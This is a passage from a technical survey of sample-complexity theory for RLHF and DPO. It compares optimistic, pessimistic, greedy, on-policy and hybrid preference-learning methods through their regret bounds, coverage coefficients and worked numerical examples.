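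To choose optimistically, the learner adds the bonus b to r̂ and takes the exact maximiser of the result as its next policy, π_k. The four-part decomposition of the gap then applies with r̂ + b as the learned reward. The reward error on π* is the average of r* − (r̂ + b), which is at most zero because r̂ + b is never below r*. The bracket that is never positive can be dropped, and the optimisation error is zero because π_k is an exact maximiser. Only the reward error on π_k remains, and it is at most twice the average bonus on π_k. This bound does not involve the unknown policy π*, so the data do not need to cover it.

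**Sum of uncertainties.** The learner samples from π_k, where the remaining error lies, so a large bonus cannot persist. The simplest case has d responses with unrelated rewards, and a response that has been scored c times has u² = 1/(1 + c). Over K rounds, these squares add up to at most d(1 + log(K/d)), which is about 79 for d = 10 and K = 10,000. The sum of the uncertainties is then at most √(10,000 × 79) ≈ 889 by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The regret is at most 2W times this sum, so the average gap per round is at most 0.18W.

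Regret therefore grows as √K, apart from logarithms, and the average gap falls as 1/√K.

The largest possible sum of squared uncertainties is a version of the eluder dimension, which measures how often functions that fit the earlier data can still disagree on new data. For rewards that are linear in d features, this sum is of order d log K. Xiong and colleagues use a related bound on the number of rounds in which the uncertainty is large. With ten features and standard scaling, the uncertainty can exceed 0.5 in at most 228 rounds and 0.1 in at most about 13,900, however long the learner continues.

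### Offline, online and hybrid guarantees

Preference labels reveal only differences in reward, so the analysis uses the uncertainty in the difference between two responses instead of the uncertainty in one. Xiong and colleagues compare the current policy's response with a different choice of second response in each of three settings, all with rewards linear in d features.

Offline, the method subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. In the same decomposition, the error on π̂ then drops out and the error on π* remains, so the gap is at most twice the bonus averaged over π*'s responses. That bonus may never shrink on a fixed dataset, so pessimism, unlike optimism, needs coverage of π*. One version of the method measures uncertainty relative to the average features of a known policy, which guarantees a result at least as good as that policy, however poor the data.

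In the online setting, a main policy maximises the learned objective without a bonus, and a second policy, the enhancer, explores. The enhancer's features differ from the main policy's in the most uncertain directions, subject to a limit on their KL divergence. To guarantee a gap of ε in at least one round, the method needs Õ(d²/(γ²ε²)) labels in total, spread over roughly d log d rounds, where 1/γ is about 5 when the reward parameters have length at most 1. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, with all other constants set to 1, this is 36 rounds of about 26,000 labels each. The method uses a validation set to choose the best round's policy, because the last round's policy is not guaranteed to reach this gap.

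The hybrid method starts from an offline dataset and draws the second response from a fixed reference policy. It needs no enhancer, but the offline data must cover the difference between π* and that reference. Xiong and colleagues prove that the gap falls as one over the square root of the number of labels when the offline and online datasets are of similar size. They point to Llama 2 as an example, whose developers used 1.5 million offline pairs and 1.4 million new ones.

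None of these bonuses has a closed form for a neural network. In practice, Xiong and colleagues suggest replacing the enhancer with a simple variant of the main policy, such as one that picks the best of several responses according to a reward model.

### Optimism without a bonus: VPO and XPO

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid computing uncertainty at all. Their method, VPO, changes how the reward is fitted. It minimises

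(negative log-likelihood of the labels) − α · J*(r),

where J*(r) is the highest objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Among rewards that explain the labels about equally well, VPO therefore prefers those that promise more.

J*(r) depends on the constant that labels cannot determine, so VPO fixes this constant by requiring the average reward to be zero under a chosen calibration policy π_cal. In the earlier example, π_ref produces B 10% of the time and β = 0.28. With π_cal = π_ref, J* is 0.32 if B is better by 1 but only 0.07 if A is better by 1, because π_ref already produces A most of the time. Before any labels arrive, VPO is therefore biased towards rewards under which the rare response is better.

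The identity behind DPO turns this into a loss on the policy. Under π, the best policy for r, the penalised reward is β log Z(x) for every response, so its average, J*(r), is the same whether the responses come from π or π_cal. The average of r under π_cal is zero, so J*(r) = −β E[log(π/π_ref)], averaged over responses from π_cal. VPO therefore minimises the DPO loss plus αβ times the average of log π on those responses. The added term pushes probability away from responses that π_cal is likely to produce. Reversing its sign gives a pessimistic method for offline data, with a gap of order 1/√n when coverage is good.

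For rewards linear in d features, with parameters of length at most C, Cen and colleagues (2024) prove that online regret is at most order

exp(2C + C/β) √(κdK),

where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is again about 163,000. Reducing the average gap to 0.1 would take about 26 trillion rounds with d = 10 and κ = 1. The method does much better than this in simulation. With ten responses and β = 1, VPO with a suitable α had slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds and lower regret in the long run.

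Xie and colleagues' XPO uses nearly the same loss. Each round compares a response from the current policy with one from π_ref, and the loss adds α log π for every π_ref response collected so far. The assumptions are weaker, since rewards need not be linear. XPO needs only that π* is in the policy class Π and that β|log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds some V. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy found in K rounds has a gap of at most order

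(V + R) e^(2R) √(C_cov log(|Π|K/δ)) · log K / √K.

The coverability C_cov is the lowest coverage coefficient that any single data distribution can achieve for the whole policy class. With two responses, it is at most 2 even if π_ref almost never produces B, because a distribution that produces each response half the time covers every policy. In the earlier example, the coverage coefficient for π_ref is about 270,000.

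The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), so XPO provably improves on online DPO, but only when β is very small. With V = R = 1, a class of 1,000 policies, C_cov = 2, δ = 0.05 and the omitted constant set to 1, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 after about 500 million rounds. Xie and colleagues' lower bound for online DPO exceeds that number only when β is below about 0.006, and developers typically use values near 0.1. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimisation problem in each round is non-convex and probably becomes harder as β falls, so it is a strong assumption that XPO solves it exactly.

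### Why the KL penalty squares the reward error

All the bounds so far fall as 1/√K, the same rate as for problems with no KL penalty. They are loose because the proof drops the term −β KL(π* ‖ π̂). *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that a proof that keeps this term can replace the reward error with its square.

This happens because the objective is flat at its peak. An error of size e in the rewards shifts the policy's log-probabilities by about e/β. Near the maximum, a shift of that size lowers the objective by about β(e/β)², or e²/β. For the prompt where the best policy produces B 80% of the time, overestimating the reward difference by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0025, and overestimating it by 0.05 lowers it by 0.0007. Without the penalty, the objective is not flat at its peak. The best policy puts all its probability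 on one response, and a small error can move all of that probability to another, which lowers the objective by the whole difference in reward between the two.

The squared-error bound derived earlier depends on the variance of r̂ − r* under a policy between π* and π̂, and the learner has no samples from that policy. Zhao and colleagues (2025) solve this by using an optimistic reward, which is never below r*. The relevant expression is therefore largest at π_k, the policy that generates the data, so the gap in round k is at most 4/β times the average squared bonus on π_k. The squared bonuses add up to only order d log K, so the proof needs no Cauchy-Schwarz step, and the regret is of order (d/β) log(NK).

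The table continues the example of ten unrelated responses, with β = 0.1 and W = 1.

| Rounds K | Average gap, older proof | Average gap, with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 2.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.005 |

Each value in the last column is the middle column's value squared, then divided by β. The faster rate therefore gives the smaller bound only once the average gap is below β, which takes about 37,000 rounds here.

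Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove this only for scores. They remark that known techniques extend the result to preference labels, but they do not carry out that proof.

### Lower bounds and the size of β

Zhao and colleagues (2024) show that this change of regime is real. For preference labels, they prove that any algorithm needs, on some problem, at least order

log N × (the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε²)

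labels to guarantee a gap of ε. The theorem covers β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256. When ε is smaller than β, the first expression is the smaller, and halving the gap takes twice as many labels. When ε is larger than β, the penalty is too weak to help, and halving the gap takes four times as many. At β = 0.1, every ε the theorem covers is in the fast regime.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds that are compatible with the fast rates because the hard problems have a small KL strength β. For any algorithm, there is a problem with d features, and a choice of β, on which the gap is at least order d/√n offline or d/√K online. For a linear class, log N is of order d, so the fast upper bound on the average gap is about d²/(βK). This is at least d/√K only when β is at most d/√K, so β in the hard online problems can be no larger than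 about the gap itself and must shrink as labels accumulate. With d = 10 and a million labels, β must be at most 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the square-root lower bound can't hold at that number of labels if a developer keeps β at 0.1.

### Two rounds can be enough

The fast rate does not require many rounds. Zhao and colleagues (2024) obtain it with two. Their algorithm collects m labels on responses from π_ref, fits a reward and finds its best policy. It then collects n more labels on responses from that policy and refits the reward on everything. For a reward range that counts as a constant, a gap of ε requires

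m of order D²/β² and n of order 1/(βε),

both multiplied by log N. D² measures how well π_ref's responses reveal errors in reward elsewhere. It is the largest squared error at any single response, relative to the mean squared error on π_ref's responses. For d linear features it can be as low as order d.

The first round must bring the reward error below β everywhere. The intermediate policy, π* and every policy between them then assign probabilities within a constant factor of one another, so data from the intermediate policy cover the final policy well regardless of π_ref. The coverage factor therefore multiplies only the number of labels needed in the first round.

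With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring log N and constants, each round needs about 10,000 labels. If the coverage factor multiplied the whole requirement, as it does in offline bounds, the total would be about a million. One of the omitted constants is large, though, because the policies' probabilities may differ by a factor of up to e⁴ ≈ 55. The method also requires π_ref to have a finite and preferably small D², which optimistic methods do not. Zhao and colleagues (2024) add that annotators need to see responses from only two fixed policies, which helps because collecting human labels while a model is still training is expensive.

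### Greedy sampling

Most developers use neither a bonus nor an optimistic loss. They sample from the current best guess, which is what theorists call greedy sampling. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a version that compares one response from the current policy with one from π_ref, for rewards between 0 and 1. They prove a regret of order

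e^(1/β) · d · log(NK/δ),

where d is again the eluder dimension. So greedy sampling also has logarithmic regret, at the price of an exponential factor. They extend the result to preferences that don't follow Bradley-Terry, where "best" means the equilibrium of a game between two policies.

The argument uses the closed form of the policy that maximises a KL-penalised reward. If the reward is between 0 and 1, any such policy gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under π_ref, so it always explores a little.

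This limit gives a bound without the eluder dimension. Since every π_k produces each response at least e^(−1/β) times as often as π_ref does, k rounds of greedy sampling are at least as informative as e^(−1/β)k labels on pairs from π_ref. The mean squared error on such pairs is then at most order e^(1/β) log N/k, and the error under any candidate policy is larger by at most another factor of e^(1/β). The gap in round k is therefore at most order e^(2/β) log N/(βk), and these gaps sum to at most a constant times log K. The argument does not use the fact that later policies are better than π_ref. The same bound holds for K labels collected from π_ref in advance, so it gives no reason to collect them online.

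The exponential factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. Xie and colleagues' example shows that online DPO cannot avoid a factor of this kind, although their exponent is eight times smaller. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used six responses and β = 1, greedy and optimistic sampling had very similar regret, with greedy sampling slightly worse in the later rounds. The theory predicts little difference at this value of β.

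### Comparing online and offline rates label by label

Wu and colleagues prove that offline learning from a fixed dataset, without pessimism, has a gap of at most order 1/n for a fixed β. Online, regret of order log K means an average gap of order log K / K. If each round supplies one label, the two rates are nearly the same, with the online rate slightly worse because of the logarithm. Online collection does not make the error fall faster with each additional label, but it can change the factor that multiplies the rate.

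Suppose the offline bound is C/(βn), where C is a coverage coefficient, and the online bound is d log K/(βK). With equal numbers of labels, the online bound is smaller only if C exceeds d log K. For d = 10 and 10,000 labels, this threshold is about 92. For the prompt where π_ref produces B 10% of the time, C is 8, and online collection has no proved advantage at any number of rounds. For the prompt where π_ref produces B four times in a million, C is about 270,000, and the online bound is far smaller.

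The actual gaps also differ for that second prompt. An offline dataset of 10,000 pairs from π_ref has a 93% chance of never including B. If B is missing, no offline method can determine whether B is better or worse than A, so it must do badly in one of the two cases.

Offline data of moderate quality can still reduce the number of online labels needed. Bose and colleagues' method, HPO (unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO), adds a sample of the offline pairs to XPO's loss in every round. For linear rewards, they prove a gap of order √(d·d_hyb/K), where d_hyb is the number of feature directions that the offline data cover poorly. If the data cover 90 of 100 directions well, the method needs a tenth as many online labels for the same guarantee. The responses that cover these directions can be good or bad.

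This bound can be lower than Bose and colleagues' own lower bound for purely online learning, but that comparison doesn't count the offline labels. In their simulation, with 500 offline pairs and 500 possible responses, HPO had a smaller gap than online DPO, online VPO and the offline methods at the same total number of labels, counting the offline ones.

### The cost of a large reward scale

In every guarantee for preference labels in this line of work, the number of labels required grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The table shows this exponential factor when the limit on rewards is 1 or 5. The limits are not defined identically across rows, so only the growth within each row is meaningful.

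| Method | Factor | Limit of 1 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | e^B | 2.7 | 150 |
| Xiong and colleagues, online | 1/γ² | 26 | 23,000 |
| XPO | e^(4R) | 55 | 490 million |
| VPO, β = 0.1 | e^(4C + 2C/β) | 26 billion | 10⁵² |

Xie and colleagues call this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. It arises because, as before, a label carries little information when one response has a much higher reward than the other. When the rewards differ by Δ, the information in a label is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 for equal rewards, 0.007 for a difference of 5 and 0.00005 for a difference of 10. XPO and the greedy method of Wu and colleagues always compare the current policy with π_ref, so their labels become less informative as the policy improves.

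Choosing different comparisons can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 10. An estimate of that difference from n direct comparisons has a variance of about 22,000/n. If nine other responses lie between them at intervals of 1, the learner can split the same n labels evenly over the ten neighbouring pairs and add up the estimated differences, which gives a variance of about 510/n. With this method, the variance grows with the square of the reward range instead of exponentially. The exponential factor therefore comes partly from which responses the algorithms compare. But the learner has to find the responses of intermediate quality that this method requires.

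### When only the top-ranked response counts

The objective J depends on the whole distribution of responses. A developer who runs the finished model at temperature zero, so that it always returns its top-ranked response, cares only whether that response is the right one. Small reward errors then matter only if they change which response is ranked first.

Suppose the two leading responses are equally likely under π_ref and their rewards differ by a small margin Δ. The difference estimated from n labels on this pair has a variance of about 4/n, so the chance of choosing the wrong response is at most about exp(−nΔ²/8). This bound falls exponentially with n, much faster than 1/n. If every online round adds a label on the pair, the expected losses over all rounds sum to at most about 8/Δ, so cumulative regret stays bounded instead of growing logarithmically.

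The guarantee is only as good as the margin:

| Margin Δ | Labels for a 1% chance of error | Total regret, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,700 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 370,000 | 800 |
| 0.001 | 37 million | 8,000 |

If π_ref favours one of the two responses, the margin includes β times the log of their probability ratio, and this term can widen or close the margin.

A minimum margin is hard to justify across many prompts, because two long answers that differ by a word may have almost the same reward. If the margins Δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each prompt has n labels on its leading pair, the average loss is the integral of Δ exp(−nΔ²/8), which is about 4/n. Mistakes on near-ties lose little reward, so the average loss still shrinks, but only at the ordinary fast rate of 1/n, and summing it over rounds gives log K again.

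## How each large batch improves the data for the next

The bound for greedy sampling also holds for K labels collected from π_ref in advance, so it cannot explain why collecting them online helps. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a better policy produces more informative comparisons, which in turn produce a better policy.

Their main theorems concern on-policy DPO, which in each round minimises the DPO loss on a fresh batch of n labelled pairs from the current policy. The loss always uses the original π_ref as its reference policy. On-policy DPO is an online preference method, but it has no reward model or reward-maximisation loop, so applying the results to RLHF takes some extra argument.

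Policies have the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y)), where φ(x,y) is a vector of d fixed features with length at most 1, and θ is a vector of d weights with length at most R. Setting θ = 0 gives π_ref, and some θ* gives the best policy π*. The true reward is βθ*·φ(x,y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The parameter error is the distance between the learned θ and θ*. If this error is ε, the suboptimality gap is at most βε².

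A policy's coverage coefficient is the smallest c such that, in every direction, the variance of the features under π* is at most c times their variance under that policy. Let C(r) be the largest coefficient among policies whose parameters are within distance r of θ*. It is 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r). The starting policy may be as far as R from θ*, so C alone means C(R).

### What labels from the starting policy cannot reveal

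Kim and colleagues prove that on some problems every offline learner needs at least order C/ε² labels to reach a parameter error of ε. For example, suppose there are two responses, and π* produces them equally often but π_ref produces the second only once in 40,000 responses. Then C is about 10,000. A million pairs from π_ref contain about 50 comparisons between the two responses, and nearly all the rest compare the first response with itself. With 50 labels, the standard error in the reward difference is at least 0.28. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 comparisons, which requires 8 million pairs, or 8C/ε² with ε = 0.1.

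The general proof uses many candidate policies that differ only on responses π_ref rarely produces. Until n is large enough, the labels contain too little information to identify the right candidate. This holds for any way of processing the labels, so it can't be fixed by pessimism, a separate reward model, or any number of policy steps. If another policy supplied the offline data, that policy's coverage replaces C.

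Xie and colleagues' lower bound concerned how long a learner must wait to see a rare good response. Under the new bound, coverage still multiplies the number of labels needed after that, at every level of accuracy. The proof sets β = 1. For smaller β, the same parameter error corresponds to a smaller reward difference, so the number of labels needed grows to C/(β²ε²).

The bound applies to learning the whole distribution π*. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that if only the top-ranked response matters, the number of comparisons offline RLHF needs grows only as log(1/ε), provided that a minimum margin like the one described earlier holds for every reward function in the learner's class. The number of labels needed still depends on coverage. In the two-response example, if the rewards differ by 0.5, reducing the chance of ranking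 the wrong response first to 1% takes about 90 comparisons between the two responses, or 1.8 million labels, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 225, or 4.5 million labels.

### One round of on-policy DPO

Let r_k be a limit on the parameter error before a round. The limit after the round follows in four steps.

1. Maximum likelihood predicts the labels well on the kind of pairs it was fitted to. For pairs from the current policy, the mean squared error in the predicted preference probabilities is of order d/n.
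2. Converting probabilities into reward differences multiplies the squared error by up to about e^(4βR), the usual cost of a large reward scale.
3. The squared error in reward differences equals 2β² times the variance, under the current policy, of the features weighted by the parameter error.
4. Moving from the current policy's variance to that of π* costs a factor of C(r_k). Dividing by λ, the smallest variance of the features in any direction under π*, then limits the parameter error itself.

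Together these give

r_{k+1}² = A · C(r_k) / (β²n), where A = 52 e^(4βR) (d/λ) × (a logarithm).

The next squared error is proportional to the coverage at the current error, divided by the batch size. In the two-response example, half of all pairs from π* would compare the two different responses, but only one in 20,000 pairs from π_ref does. A label on a pair from π* is therefore about as informative as 10,000 labels on pairs from π_ref.

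### How many rounds it takes to overtake offline training

Kim and colleagues take β to be about 1/R, which keeps the size of the rewards constant. If the batch size is at least A·C/s² for some shrink factor s below 1, each round multiplies the error bound by at most s. After K rounds the error is at most R·s^K. This bound decays exponentially until it reaches a floor of order R/√n, which depends on the batch size. More rounds with the same batch size cannot lower this floor.

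Take R = 5, C = 10,000 and a target error of 0.1, which corresponds to a suboptimality gap of at most 0.002 at β = 0.2. Without constants and logarithms, the published result gives:

- offline: C/ε² = 1,000,000 labels
- on-policy: ln(R/ε) ≈ 4 rounds, each with a batch equal to the larger of C = 10,000 and R²/ε² = 2,500, or about 40,000 labels in all.

Both figures are too low, even with A set to 1. The offline figure leaves out the factor 1/β² = 25. For the on-policy method, the recursion with a batch of exactly C gives r₁² = R², so the first round does not reduce r. To reach the target in K rounds, each round must multiply r by (ε/R)^(1/K), which requires batches of C(R/ε)^(2/K).

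| Rounds K | Labels per round | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (offline) | 25,000,000 | 25,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 71,000 | 283,000 |
| 8 | 27,000 | 213,000 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 261,000 |

Most of the saving comes from the second round. The first round samples from π_ref, so it is the same as offline DPO and cannot have an advantage over it. Beyond about eight rounds, the total rises again because every batch must still exceed C.

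This table assumes only that each round achieves its required shrinkage. If coverage grows exponentially with distance, as it does in the problems used to prove the lower bound, the error falls faster. The next table applies the recursion with C(r) rising from 1 at r = 0 to 10,000 at r = 5 and batches of 40,000 labels. The last column is the limit for offline DPO on the same total number of labels.

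| Round | Coverage during the round | On-policy error limit | Offline error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 1.3 |

On-policy training overtakes in round two and reaches its floor in round three. More generally, it overtakes in round two if the first batch more than halves the coverage coefficient, which in this example takes a batch of about 11,700.

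Kim and colleagues describe the difference as an exponential separation in overhead. Both methods still need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² once ε is small, but C multiplies that number offline and only log(1/ε) on-policy. If π_ref already covers π* well, on-policy sampling gains little. The on-policy algorithm also discards its earlier batches, so after four rounds the final policy depends on a quarter of the labels. With C = 2, offline DPO trained on all the labels has a squared error limit half as large as the on-policy algorithm's.

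### Batches below the threshold

With batches of 9,000 in the same example, the error limit after one round is 5.3, above the starting limit of 5, so the theorem guarantees no improvement however many rounds follow. With batches of 11,000, the limit falls below 0.1 after five rounds, using 55,000 labels in total. The bound therefore has a sharp threshold in batch size, although real performance may change more gradually.

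A small batch can also make the policy worse. In the earlier example, π_ref produces B 10% of the time, B's reward is higher than A's by 1, and β = 0.28. Suppose implicit reward differences can range from −2 to 2. A batch of ten pairs contains about two comparisons between A and B. In about 11% of such batches, at least one of these comparisons occurs and all of them favour A. DPO then sets B's implicit reward 2 below A's, the limit, and the next policy produces B about once in 11,000 responses. The next batch of ten pairs will almost certainly not include B, so the mistake persists.

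Keeping the old labels would help here. The greedy method that Wu and colleagues analyse refits on all the labels collected so far, and its logarithmic regret bound holds even with one labelled pair per round.

### What the theorem assumes

The policy class is the most restrictive assumption, because ordinary training changes a language model's features as well as its last layer. The DPO loss is convex within this class, so finding its exact minimum in every round is realistic, but doing so isn't realistic for a full neural network.

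Realisability requires the policy class to contain π*. If it does not, Kim and colleagues note that the results still hold with an additive error, which extra rounds cannot remove. The labels must also follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. If another language model supplies the labels, training converges to that model's preferences.

Bounded rewards keep the factor e^(4βR) finite, but it grows from 55 when βR = 1 to about 3,000 when βR = 2. Even when βR = 1, the full constant A is at least 280,000 for ten features, before the logarithm, because λ is at most 1/d. The thresholds of around 10,000 in the examples therefore illustrate how the bound behaves, but a developer couldn't use them to choose a batch size.

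The theorem also requires the features to vary in every direction under π*. A small β reduces this variation, because π* then puts nearly all its probability on a few responses. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref and have features of +1 and −1. If their rewards differ by 1 and β = 0.1, then 1/λ is about 5,500. The bound multiplies the required batch size by this factor, even though π_ref covers both responses well.

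### What carries over to RLHF

If the reward model uses the same features as the policy, fitting it to each batch and maximising it exactly gives the same policy as on-policy DPO. The theorem therefore also covers RLHF that retrains the reward model in every label round. For PPO with a frozen reward model, where K = 1, the offline lower bound applies instead.

Stopping policy training early adds an error that can be calculated from the earlier recursion for natural-gradient steps. If each round starts from π_ref and takes t exact steps, the policy's parameters are 1 − (1 − ηβ)^t times those of the exact maximiser. This adds at most R(1 − ηβ)^t to the parameter error. With R = 5 and ηβ = 0.2, the added error is at most about 1.6 after 5 steps and 0.05 after 21. In the example above, with A still set to 1, three rounds, each with 40,000 labels and 21 policy steps, would therefore keep the total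 error below 0.1.

The idea that better policies give better coverage does not depend on linear features. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, measure coverage by the average of π*/π over responses from π*. For true rewards between 0 and R_max, and policies whose probabilities stay within a factor of exp(R_max/β) of π_ref's, they prove that this average is at most

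1 + κ · (suboptimality gap of π)/β,

where κ is of order exp(2R_max/β). The result holds regardless of how training produced π. It relies on the KL penalty, because without one a policy can always choose a second-best response that is almost as good as the best, and so have a tiny gap but infinite coverage.

The guarantee weakens as κ grows. At R_max = 1 and β = 1, κ is 9.3, so a gap of 0.1 ensures a coverage coefficient below 2. At β = 0.1, even a gap of 0.002 ensures only that the coefficient is below about 10 million.

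### Changing the batch size between rounds

Equal batches waste labels because the number needed to halve the error changes as the error falls. Under the recursion with A = 1, halving the error from r takes a batch of 4R²C(r)/r² labels. In the example with exponential coverage, the required batch is 40,000 labels at an error of 5, 1,600 at 2.5 and 640 at 1.25. It then rises again, to about 5,500 at 0.16, because a precise estimate needs many labels even with perfect coverage.

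A better schedule uses batches of 40,000, 1,600, 640 and finally about 7,900 labels, which brings the error from 0.6 to 0.1. It takes about 50,000 labels in four rounds, compared with 120,000 for three equal batches of 40,000. Kim and colleagues prove a general version for problems where coverage grows faster than the square of the distance. Batches shrink geometrically for order log R rounds, and one last batch determines the final precision. The number of rounds no longer depends on ε, and the total number of labels is of the same order as the first and last batches combined.

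A developer doesn't know the coverage or the current error, so choosing such a schedule in practice would take guesswork. The theory still supports collecting many labels at the start and again at the end.

### Two rounds with designed comparisons

The large first batch is needed only because π_ref is a poor source of comparisons. Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to be informative. They build this distribution from a G-optimal design, a standard tool in experimental statistics that minimizes the largest prediction variance over all possible data points. Preference labels reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt, so they first subtract an average from the features for each prompt.

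For the two-response problem, the design produces each response half the time. If half the pairs in a batch of 10,000 come from the design, about 2,500 pairs compare the two different responses. A batch from π_ref would probably contain one such pair or none.

Two rounds are then enough. Labels from the design make the first policy's probabilities similar to those of π*, so the second batch, half of which comes from that policy, covers π* well. Each batch needs on the order of dR²/ε² labels, which is 25,000 for d = 10, R = 5 and ε = 0.1. This number does not depend on C or 1/λ. The guarantee is weaker in that it measures error only in directions that matter under π*. It also requires ε to be at most of order 1/d.

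Zhao and colleagues (2024) also needed only two rounds, but their first round sampled from π_ref, which had to have good coverage. Xiong and colleagues' exploration method avoids that requirement but takes roughly d log d rounds and recomputes its exploring policy in each. The optimal design can instead be computed before training, but the computation involves every possible response to every prompt, which is impossible for ordinary text. It might also select responses that no sensible policy would produce, and annotators would have to compare them.

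### Replacing labels with reward-model scores

Another variant, which Kim and colleagues call reward distillation, is closer to RLHF with a frozen reward model. In each round, the policy generates pairs of responses, the reward model scores them, and a regression fits the difference in the policy's implicit rewards to the difference in scores. The method keeps the original π_ref as the reference, unlike REBEL, whose policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring responses. The rounds collect no new labels, so K, as defined here, stays at 1. Each round is a large policy update.

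Because the scores contain no label noise, a policy that fits n score differences exactly can disagree with the reward model on only about a fraction p/n of new pairs, where p measures the complexity of the class. With p = 10 and n = 10,000, that is one pair in a thousand. For a shrink factor s, the error after K′ rounds is at most of order

the largest of Rp/(sn), R·s^K′ and ε_RM,

again provided that the batch exceeds a coverage threshold. The first term falls as 1/n, whereas the parameter error of on-policy DPO falls as 1/√n. This requires the policy class to be able to reproduce the reward model exactly. Otherwise the rate returns to 1/√n.

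The last term, ε_RM, is the reward model's average absolute error on responses from π*, ignoring any constant offset for each prompt, divided by β. More distillation rounds do not reduce it. At β = 0.2, an average reward error of 0.02 gives ε_RM = 0.1, and halving β doubles it. If the reward model was trained on pairs produced by π_ref, the offline lower bound limits how small this error can be in the worst case.

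### Choosing pairs to speed up gradient steps

The choice of pairs also affects how many gradient steps DPO needs, even with unlimited labels. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study DPO with exact gradients on a policy with one parameter per response. They track δ, the gap between a pair's true reward difference and its implicit reward difference.

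For a pair whose rewards differ by z, the DPO gradient is roughly proportional to δ times the slope of the sigmoid at z. The slope is 0.25 for equal rewards and 0.20 for a difference of 1, so under uniform sampling some errors shrink faster than others. Sampling each pair in proportion to the inverse of the slope would even this out. That inverse is

2 + e^z + e^(−z),

which suggests a mixture. Uniformly sampled pairs supply the constant. For the exponential terms, the sampler draws one response with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r). Since the true reward r is unknown, the practical version uses the implicit reward instead. With the right step size, the part of the new error proportional to δ cancels, and what remains is of order δ².

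For rewards between 0 and 1, starting from π_ref, the largest error after T gradient steps is at most 0.588^T with uniform sampling and 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the practical mixture. The first bound guarantees an error below one in a million after 27 steps, and the second after 5. In optimisation, the first rate is called linear and the second quadratic. Shi, Zhou and Du also give a three-response problem on which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly.

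The quadratic rate depends on exact gradients. With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers converge linearly to an error of at most 14 times the noise scale. Whether uniform sampling has a similar guarantee is an open question.

This analysis treats offline DPO and on-policy DPO as uniform sampling with different weights on the responses, so going on-policy does not by itself improve the rate. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' separation, which arises because labels are noisy and finite in number, two problems that exact gradients remove. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does, however, prove that higher-quality preferred responses make online DPO converge faster in a simplified model with linear targets and Gaussian responses.

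Shi, Zhou and Du tested an approximation of their mixed sampler on language models, using labels from a reward model. After three rounds on the Safe-RLHF dataset, its win rate against the reference model on test prompts was 80.7%, compared with 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 73.3% for ordinary DPO. On a second dataset the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%, and the lead over on-policy DPO was within the variation between training runs. They used the same reward model to calculate the win rates, so these results show how well each method optimised that model's scores, and people might judge the responses differently.

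## When further updates stop helping or do harm

The convergence rates in the earlier sections describe how fast training approaches its target. If that target differs from the best policy π*, extra updates eventually stop helping and can make the policy worse.

### When to stop training on a fixed reward model

With a frozen reward model, the suboptimality gap is at most the statistical error plus the optimisation error, and policy steps directly reduce only the optimisation error. A sensible rule is to train until the two errors are about equal. The bound is then about twice the statistical error, so no amount of further training could reduce it by more than about half.

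In the earlier example with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the statistical error was 0.032, and the optimisation error after t natural-gradient steps was below 1.25(1 − ηβ)^(2t). Under the rule, this run stops after 9 steps at ηβ = 0.2, 183 at ηβ = 0.01 and 1,832 at ηβ = 0.001.

With a KL penalty, more labels justify only a slightly longer run. Four times as many labels would halve the statistical error, and the run at ηβ = 0.01 should then continue to step 217. Without the penalty, the natural gradient's bound falls only as 2/t, so the same increase in labels would double the stopping time, from 63 steps to 125.

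A developer can't observe the optimisation error but can estimate it from the learned objective Ĵ. When the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, the remaining improvement is proportional to the latest gain. At ηβ = 0.01 it is about 49 times that gain, so under the rule the developer would stop once Ĵ rises by less than 0.00065 per step. With sampled responses, the developer would have to average the gain over many steps.

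This rule treats the statistical error as fixed. But that error depends on which responses the policy produces, and training changes them.

### How reward errors grow as the policy moves

Suppose a prompt has three responses, and the reward model badly overrates the rarest one.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

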